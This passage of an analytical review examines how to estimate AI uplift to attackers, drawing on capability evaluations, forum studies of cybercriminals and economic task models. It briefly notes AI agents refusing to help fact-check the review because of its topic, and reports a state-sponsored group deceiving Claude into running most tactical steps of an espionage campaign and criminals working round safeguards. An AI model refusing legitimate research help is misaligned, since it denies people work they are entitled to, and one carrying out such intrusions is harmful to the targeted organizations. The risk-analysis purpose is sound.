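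Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks no longer distinguished between models, but a set of harder ones still did. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks, which makes the gains more worrying than a rise in the average score alone would. But the link between those tasks and real attacks is still a theory. Even SecureBio, whose benchmarks AI companies cite when they release models, says it is an open question how scores translate into real-world risk.

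Newer evaluations try to fix some of these problems. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's models predicted the results of 21 unpublished experiments, which avoids leakage because the models couldn't have memorized the answers. In another, GPT-6.2 Astra attempted a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms. This is closer to a cyber range because it requires a sequence of steps, but a simulation can't show whether a beginner could carry them out by hand.

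Low scores on capability evaluations were probably more informative than high scores are now. A model that can't answer basic questions is unlikely to help anyone much, so a company could once use a poor result as evidence that its model was safe. It can't use a nearly perfect score that way, but the score doesn't show how dangerous the model is either.

Safeguards also widen the gap between a model's score and the help people actually get from it. When Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in the review, nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject. This shows that a model with relevant knowledge can still be of little use to an ordinary user who wants it, though one researcher's experience doesn't measure how well safeguards stop attackers.

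### AI did "80 to 90%" of a spying campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group that had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. The group, which Anthropic said was sponsored by the Chinese state, targeted about 30 organizations. The report's best-known finding, which AI Era's *GTG-1002* quotes, is that AI independently carried out 80 to 90% of the group's "tactical operations".

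Other people soon described the figure more broadly. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a news report, gives it as a share of "the intrusion lifecycle". Paul Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a law firm memo, gives it as a share of "the operation". These are different claims, because an operation includes deciding whom to spy on and why, which few people would call tactical.

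People must have done at least some of that other work. Somebody wanted the information, decided to target those organizations, set up several copies of Claude to work on them, and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. These jobs might have taken only a few actions, but the campaign couldn't have happened without them.

The share also depends heavily on what the analyst counts. Suppose planning a wedding takes 1,000 actions, and an AI does 900 of them while a human planner does 100. If each of the AI's actions takes a second and each of the planner's takes ten minutes, the AI does 90% of the actions but accounts for only about 1.5% of the working time. If 500 of the AI's actions were pointless emails, a better AI could skip them and do the same job with 400 actions, but its share of the actions would fall to 80%.

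Wasted actions may have been a problem in the spying campaign. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, cite a rebuttal by the journalist Dan Goodin that suggests a high failure rate. They also note that, by Anthropic's account, the group used AI to coordinate existing open-source tools on a larger scale and didn't invent new methods.

The share of actions performed by AI doesn't measure uplift, however the analyst counts them, because it has no baseline. A state-sponsored group presumably had skilled staff and automated tools already. Without Claude, it might have attacked the same 30 organizations with more people, attacked only ten, or not started. The 80 to 90% figure is compatible with all three possibilities, which imply very different amounts of uplift. AI could also provide a large uplift while performing a small share of the actions, if it did the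 one task that nobody in a group could do.

The report is still valuable because it documents that a capable group chose to give AI a large part of an operation against real targets, which a test in a simulated network can't show. But it covers one case, which Anthropic selected and described using data outsiders can't check. Hughes and colleagues warn that companies have an incentive to present small-scale experiments with AI as a major phenomenon.

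### Criminals' forums show few newly capable beginners

Hughes and colleagues studied whether AI had changed ordinary cybercrime. They searched a collection of underground forums for discussions of AI and found 97,895 threads from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 10, 2025. They read about 3,200 of these closely, and one of the researchers read more than 20,000 others. They later extended the data to July 10, 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads.

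Hughes and colleagues found little sign that AI had helped beginners become capable hackers by the end of 2025. People who could already program used chatbots to save time, mostly on ordinary software. Beginners often couldn't tell when the code was wrong or didn't know how to fix it. Members were very interested in chatbots sold specifically for crime, but the researchers found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with them.

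The baseline explains much of this, because forum members can already get ready-made scripts, sometimes for free. A beginner who wants to commit a common kind of cybercrime may not need to write any code. Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill is now only marginally important in this kind of crime, and that administration, finding customers and avoiding detection matter more. AI had a larger effect in areas that criminals had already automated heavily, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams.

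The researchers also used an AI model to sort the threads. It labeled 106 of them, about 0.1%, as accounts of someone overcoming a barrier with AI's help, but when they read the threads, they found that the detailed labels were almost always wrong. Their conclusion therefore depends on their own reading, which is slower and more subjective but probably much more accurate.

From January 2026, forum members widely adopted Claude for programming. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results, and people who finished a project often complained that they couldn't make money from it. This later part of the study draws on a close reading of 575 threads and ends four months before the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so it can't show how criminals will use models of that strength.

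The forums are open to anyone, so they are a poor guide to governments and closed criminal groups. People who use AI successfully may also keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were making a big difference, somebody would be selling tools or advice based on it, as happened with earlier innovations. That is a good argument about people who make a living by selling to other criminals, but it is less convincing for beginners, who may never need to join a forum if they get enough help from an AI.

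*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) examines AI across six stages of activity on a fraud forum, which is close to what a task-based analysis would need. The last two stages, in which criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money, contained only eight mentions of AI among more than 1,000 events. Most of the discussion of AI was in an earlier stage, where people build up their capabilities. The study concludes that its data only partly support the idea that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime. However, the data count mentions of AI rather than uses of it, and people may have less reason to discuss AI in the later stages.

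### Where the evidence conflicts

Zero Energy and the other evaluations are evidence of capability, while Anthropic's report and the forum studies are mainly evidence of adoption. A model's ability to compromise a hardened network is consistent with most criminals using AI to write spam. The tests had no safeguards, whereas forum members complained that ways around safeguards often stopped working within a week. Criminals also choose the methods that pay best, which may not be the most technically impressive.

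The evidence conflicts more sharply on beginners. RAND's researchers inferred from tests of models available in April 2026 that AI agents had put hacking within reach of novices, but beginners on forums were still struggling in the first half of that year. The researchers ran the agents themselves on practice challenges, while the beginners were trying to make something that worked in the real world and earned money. Some beginners may also have been using weaker tools. The forum study is better evidence of what typical beginners had achieved by July, and the tests are probably a better guide to what a determined beginner could do soon afterwards.

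Evidence of harm is the weakest. The evaluations had no real victims, and forum posts seldom include how much victims lost. Anthropic's report describes a real campaign, but not what the same group would have done without AI. Estimating the added harm would require both the losses from AI-assisted attacks and a credible estimate of what the losses would have been without AI.

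## Where does breaking an operation into tasks mislead?

An estimate built from tasks could be badly wrong even if every task score were accurate. Combining the scores can introduce error, because a plain average treats each task as a separate contribution to the result. The task list also describes how people worked before they had AI, and it leaves out things that aren't tasks, such as whether anyone wants to attack.

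### A single weak step can ruin the whole

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunctioned at the launch temperature. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) uses the accident to introduce a model of work in which a mistake in any task can spoil the product.

Each worker in the model has a skill level *q* between 0 and 1, which is the share of the product's full value that survives the worker's task on average. A *q* of 0.95 can describe someone who ruins one product in 20, or someone who always takes 5% off the value. Leaving machinery aside, expected output is:

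expected output = n × B × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *B* is the output per worker if everyone works perfectly. Kremer assumes that workers' mistakes are independent of each other and that a firm can't replace one good worker with several mediocre ones.

Suppose a bakery makes wedding cakes in ten steps, and a mistake at any step ruins the cake. If every step succeeds 90% of the time, 35% of the cakes turn out well. An AI that raises nine of the steps to 99% brings this to 82%. At a second bakery, the tenth step succeeds only 5% of the time, and the same AI helps with the other nine:

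| | Average of the ten steps | Cakes that turn out well |
|---|---|---|
| First bakery, no AI | 90% | 35% |
| First bakery, with AI | 98.1% | 82% |
| Second bakery, no AI | 81.5% | 1.9% |
| Second bakery, with AI | 89.6% | 4.6% |

AI multiplies the number of good cakes by about 2.4 at both bakeries, but it saves 47 of every 100 cakes at the first and fewer than three at the second. The average of the ten steps rises by 8.1 points at both, so neither the multiple nor the average shows this difference.

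Suppose the second bakery instead gets an AI that helps only with the tenth step, raising its success rate from 5% to 90%. The average rises by 8.5 points, almost the same as before, but the share of good cakes rises from 1.9% to 35%. Averaging overstates uplift when AI helps with every step except the hardest, and understates it when AI greatly improves the hardest step.

SaferAI's published cyber models already avoid this problem by multiplying the steps' chances of success instead of averaging them. But the analyst still has to know which step is hard, and records of successful attacks tend not to show this.

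Economists have also begun to build bottlenecks into exposure scores, with less success so far. Under the rubric in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, an AI rater splits each task into subtasks and identifies the bottleneck before choosing a label. But the rubric defines the bottleneck as the subtasks that take up most of the worker's time, and a short step can still make the whole task fail. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) uses an index that rates 2,087 work activities on AI's ability to do them and on how risky automating them would be for a business. A high risk rules out automation, however capable the AI is. This veto is closer to Kremer's idea than an average is, but it applies to one activity at a time, and criminals may accept risks that would stop a business.

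### Multiplying can mislead too

Kremer's model suits work in which nobody can undo a mistake. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* describes another kind of work, in which two mediocre workers get as much done as one excellent worker. Some crime is like this. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) points out that if AI errors make 10% of attempts fail, a criminal who attacks many victims loses only about 10% of the value.

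Retries also weaken the effect of a hard step. If the second bakery can repeat its tenth step up to 20 times without spoiling the cake, that step succeeds 64% of the time instead of 5%, and the share of good cakes without AI rises from 1.9% to 25%. An AI that guaranteed the tenth step would succeed would then raise the share only to 39%. An analyst who multiplied the one-try figures would set the baseline far too low and greatly overstate the uplift. But retrying helps only if failures come from bad luck, because someone who doesn't know how to do a step will keep failing at it.

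SaferAI partly accounts for retries by estimating the number of attempts separately from the chance that each attempt succeeds. This covers repeating a whole attack, but not repeating a single step partway through.

The position of the weak step also matters. Kremer describes a version of the model in which workers do the tasks in order and stop when they find a mistake, so a late mistake wastes more work than an early one. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before Rembrandt did the face and hands. If each of the second bakery's steps takes a day, a good cake takes about 67 days of work on average when the 5% step comes first and about 336 days when it comes last. The chance of success per cake is 1.9% in both cases, so multiplying the chances for each step doesn't capture the difference in work.

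Errors in the estimates multiply too. If ten probabilities are each 5% too high, their average is 5% too high, but their product is 63% too high. Raters often disagree by much more than 5% about how much AI helps with a task. Multiplying is still better when every step has to work, but it requires more accurate estimates than averaging does.

### AI can help with a task that it does badly

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply Kremer's model to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better, an effect Gans and Goldfarb call "focus".

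Output can rise even when a machine does a task slightly worse than the worker did, as Imas explains in an essay on the model. For example, a wedding planner might have 40 hours for four tasks, each of which gains four percentage points of quality per hour. Spending ten hours on each task gives 40% quality on each, and overall quality is the product of the four, or 2.6%. If an AI then does two of the tasks at 30% quality, the planner can spend 20 hours on each of the other two and reach 80%. Overall quality is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 5.8%, more than twice as high as before.

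An exposure rater would miss this gain because the usual rubric requires equal quality. Neither of the planner's two tasks would count, so the score would be zero.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual exposure scores overstate how many workers AI will replace when tasks depend on one another. The same dependence can make the scores understate uplift to attackers, because the concern there is that attackers become more productive. The effect is probably largest for an attacker working alone, who can use the hours saved on one task for another. In a group like Conti, time saved on bookkeeping wouldn't have helped the programmers much. The effect also requires that extra time improve the hard task, which it may not if the attacker lacks the skill. Nobody appears to have used Gans and Goldfarb's published model to estimate uplift to attackers.

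### Neighboring steps can go to AI together

Both Kremer's model and an exposure score deal with one task at a time. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, argue that firms will often hand over several neighboring steps at once. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. A person can also give AI a whole run of steps, called a chain, and check only the final output. If the output is wrong, the AI starts the chain again. The expected human time is:

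time for a chain = time to prompt and check once ÷ product of AI's success rates

They give an example with three steps in a row. Treating the figures as minutes:

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, including the check | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

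Someone choosing the faster method for each step would do the first two by hand and use AI for the third, taking 35.4 minutes in total. If AI does all three as a chain, an attempt works only 26% of the time, but each attempt takes only the four minutes needed for the last step. The expected time to succeed is therefore 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes.

None of these steps is exposed under the time-halving test, because AI cuts the time by only 44% even on the third step. The exposure score would therefore be zero, although the chain cuts the total time from 39 minutes by hand to 15.6 minutes. Scoring the steps separately can greatly understate what AI can do.

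The order of the steps can also make a score too high. In another example, Demirer and colleagues take two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the fastest method is to do everything by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI does both as a chain and the total falls to about 24 minutes. If each step gets the same score in either order, the average is also the same, and counting the two better steps as exposed would overstate AI's use when the steps alternate.

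Chaining can also make progress look sudden. In a third example, AI quality runs from 0 to 1, and a two-step job takes 14 minutes by hand. Below a quality of 0.5, AI isn't worth using. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it's worth using only on the easy step, and the time gradually falls to a little over ten minutes. Above about 0.92, handing over both steps together is faster, and the time falls to four minutes as quality approaches 1. Anyone who extended the earlier trend in a straight line would have expected a much smaller gain. Demirer and colleagues call such points reorganization thresholds.

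### The evidence for chaining is suggestive

Demirer and colleagues tested the theory with records of how people use Claude and two lists of work steps. One was O\*NET, which doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. The other was a catalogue of business processes in which practitioners had listed 13,482 steps in sequence.

In both lists, people gave AI longer runs of consecutive steps than chance would produce, but the average run was short, at 1.45 tasks in O\*NET and 1.16 steps in the catalogue. Similar steps are often next to each other, which could produce runs without any chaining, so the researchers also compared similar tasks in different occupations. After they allowed for the kind of occupation or activity, a task was four to six percentage points more likely to go to AI if AI did the task immediately before or after it.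 That difference is substantial because AI did only 13% of O\*NET tasks.

Among processes in the catalogue with the same share of exposed steps, a one standard deviation increase in how scattered those steps were was associated with a share of AI-executed steps 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. The estimates in O\*NET were also negative but too small to distinguish from zero. Demirer and colleagues suggest the catalogue gives a clearer result because people who knew the work recorded the order of the steps. That is plausible, but they had to borrow the catalogue's AI labels from the most similar O\*NET tasks, and only 4% of its steps counted as done by AI. They also say their results are associations and don't show that scattering causes people to use AI less.

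RAND's cyber results fit the theory, since an agent that ran whole sequences by itself succeeded where most novices with a chatbot got stuck. But the agent also used newer models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of chaining tasks from the effect of better AI.

Chaining may be less useful to attackers than to firms. The model assumes that a failed attempt wastes only time and that the user can tell whether the final output is right. But a failed intrusion may alert the victim, and many beginners in the Active Site trial didn't notice that the AI had given them the wrong materials for a task. Still, the user of a chain needs only the skill to check its last step, so chaining could help unskilled people a great deal when checking is easy.

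As a partial remedy, Demirer and colleagues offer a "fragmentation index", which measures how scattered the steps suitable for AI are. They prove that it tracks the lowest achievable cost of the work, but only loosely. Under their proof, two processes with the same index could differ tenfold in cost. An analyst would also need to know the order of the steps in an attack and how reliably AI performs each one. An attack chain gives the order only of broad stages.

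### The roles may change as well as the speed

An analyst who works from a list of past roles assumes that the next group will divide the work the same way. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who classifies images and advises other doctors. If AI starts to read the images, the hospital might have the radiologist oversee the AI too, or hire a separate specialist to do it. Studies that hold the old job fixed don't account for this choice.

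The resulting error can go in either direction. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that ignoring how jobs are redesigned can even reverse the apparent effect of AI exposure on wages, and that researchers have to measure how jobs changed to learn which way the error goes. They can use job advertisements to do this for firms, but few attackers leave similar records, so their changes would be hard to measure.

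It also matters whether AI takes over the expert or the routine part of a job. *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains that when software removes an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is more demanding and fewer people qualify for it, whereas when technology removes the most demanding part of a job, more people can do it. Suppose a cake decorator spends half the week on paperwork and half on sugar flowers. An AI that did all the paperwork and a machine that made all the flowers would each cover half the job, but only the machine would let a beginner open a competing shop.

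If AI took over the tasks in an attack that require rare skills, it could add many new attackers, which an average over tasks would understate. If AI took over only routine tasks, the same average would overstate how much it helped beginners. Economists have published a way to separate these two cases. *AI Exposure Scores* describes a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. The study found that automation predicted wage stagnation and job loss only when it lowered the expertise a job needed. Analysts could draw the same distinction for an attack's tasks if they knew which ones required rare skills.

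### AI changes which operations are worth attempting

Demirer and colleagues assume that the steps themselves stay the same, so their model leaves out work that only becomes worthwhile because of AI. Carlini and colleagues consider how this could affect crime for profit. They start from a simple formula:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of preparing the attack

Preparing an attack has usually been expensive, so criminals have either used the same method on huge numbers of people or spent a lot of skilled labor on one valuable target. Software with 10,000 users was seldom worth attacking, because preparing the attack cost less than for software with ten million users, but not a thousand times less. Tailoring an attack to each ordinary victim also cost too much. Carlini and colleagues argue that AI could make both kinds of attack worthwhile by replacing most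 of the skilled labor.

A caterer could write a different menu for each of 180 wedding guests, but at half an hour each, that would take 90 hours, so nobody does it. If AI cut the time to a few seconds per guest, some caterers might offer it. Records of past weddings wouldn't include this task, so an analyst who scored them would see that AI sped up the old work but miss the new service.

Carlini and colleagues tested part of their argument on a public archive of half a million company emails. A language model found about twice as many passwords as standard scanning software, with far fewer false alarms. But the model cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the software, so in 2025 the extra information may often not have been worth the price. They expected prices to keep falling, and noted that a small model already outperformed the original GPT-4 for a hundredth of the price.

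Carlini and colleagues' formula covers only criminals who want money, and the forum study by Hughes and colleagues found that many of those who had built something with AI still couldn't earn anything from it. Carlini and colleagues were too cautious in May 2025, when they thought AI was unlikely to help sophisticated attackers much against a single valuable target because it was worse than human experts at finding and exploiting weaknesses. Models have since compromised the UK AI Security Institute's hardest practice network without human help, so AI may be making such attacks easier too.

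Leaving out new operations biases an estimate of uplift downward. The missing harm is smaller if attackers give up an old operation to try a new one, because only the difference in harm between the two counts. Published models correct this only partly, at best. SaferAI's models let the number of attackers and attempts grow, but only within scenarios that the researchers chose in advance.

### Most terrorists choose simple weapons

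Task scoring usually assumes that someone has already decided to carry out a particular attack. Terrorism researchers often argue that this decision matters more than technical ability. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from an American think tank, reports that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Most groups are short of resources, and a failed experiment can expose their members or get them killed, so they prefer methods they know work. CSIS expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, but doesn't expect a dramatic increase in sophisticated attacks.

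Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* makes a related argument based on interviews with biosecurity professionals. Biological weapons are hard to make. They are also bad weapons for almost any practical goal, because the attacker can't control when they take effect or whom they harm. AI makes simpler attacks easier to plan too, so it may not make biological weapons more attractive by comparison.

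If this is right, a high exposure score for an unpopular kind of attack overstates the added harm. Making an operation ten times easier adds no harm if nobody wants to attempt it. But it doesn't follow that AI adds little harm overall. If AI helps with simple attacks as much as with complicated ones, some of the uplift will go to simple attacks, which get less attention in debates about AI.

Past choices also can't show what attackers would do if the difficult options became easier. Suppose 80% of couples serve a buffet at their wedding. They may like buffets, or they may be unable to afford waiters, and a record of past weddings wouldn't show which. If waiters became almost free, only the couples who like buffets would keep them. CSIS says terrorists are conservative because familiar methods are cheap and reliable. AI could make other methods cheaper and more reliable too. CSIS also describes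 terrorists as capable adopters of other people's technology, and says that AI lets less-trained people do things that used to require experts.

The preference for simple weapons is good evidence about the typical terrorist. It's much weaker evidence about rare catastrophic attacks, because only a few people have to want one, as Aum Shinrikyo's leaders did. Still, some of Olvera's reasons for the preference would remain even if AI removed every technical difficulty in making a weapon. For example, there would still be weapons that nobody can aim. Olvera accepts that the situation could change, for example if automated laboratories reduced the competence needed or economic upheaval gave more people a grievance.

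AI might also affect motive directly. CSIS warns that chatbots could act as recruiters or mentors, confirming people's grievances and keeping them engaged for long periods. It adds that most isolated people never become terrorists and that exposure to extremist material rarely leads to violence by itself. An estimate that assumes a fixed number of willing attackers would be too low if chatbots created more of them.

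Righetti and SaferAI offer a partial remedy by making one estimate of how many people try and another of their chance of success. This makes the assumption visible, although the number of people who try is still largely guesswork.

### A group also needs trust

CSIS says advanced terrorist operations usually require trust, coordination, secrecy, money and experience, and that AI doesn't replace an organization. Many attacks fail because the attackers are inexperienced, can't handle the stress or get the logistics wrong. A task list might record that one member passed work to another, but not that they had known each other for ten years and would keep quiet if arrested.

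Leaving trust out of the task list probably makes estimates of AI uplift to groups too high, because AI could speed up every listed task without making the members more loyal. The estimates can also be too low if AI lets one person do the work of several, because that person would need to trust fewer partners and would have fewer chances of meeting an informant.

The model by Demirer and colleagues includes the time a worker spends explaining what they have done when they pass a job to someone else. That time is one reason professors wipe their own boards when a cheaper worker could do it. For criminals, a hand-off also carries a risk of betrayal. The model doesn't include that risk, and none of the published estimates of uplift measure trust directly.

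### Defenders use AI too

Most tests of uplift give AI to the attacker and leave the defenses as they were. This is like letting only one of two chess players use a computer. That player will win more often, but if both players get the same help, the results may hardly change.

Ignoring defenders' use of AI biases estimates of uplift upward whenever AI helps the defenders. Suppose AI raises an attack's chance of success from 10% to 20%, and defenders then use AI to halve it. The chance is 10% again, but a test against the old defenses would have shown a doubling. CSIS expects AI to strengthen counterterrorism, though often at substantial risk to privacy and civil liberties.

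Defenders won't all benefit at the same time. A large bank can probably install new protection sooner than a small charity, and attackers can look for whoever is slowest. Carlini and colleagues say that software with few users is already less well protected than popular software. If AI makes those users worth attacking before it improves their defenses, they could suffer much more harm even while better-protected targets become safer.

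Published estimates only partly account for what defenders might do. SaferAI's models assume that defenders don't adapt. The 2025 biorisk survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked experts to estimate the risk with and without stronger safeguards, but it didn't cover everything defenders might do with AI. Asking for both figures is still useful because different decisions need different ones. A company about to release a model to everyone should count the help the model gives defenders. A government that wants to know what criminals could do next month with a stolen model should mostly leave that help out, since its defenders may not have the model.
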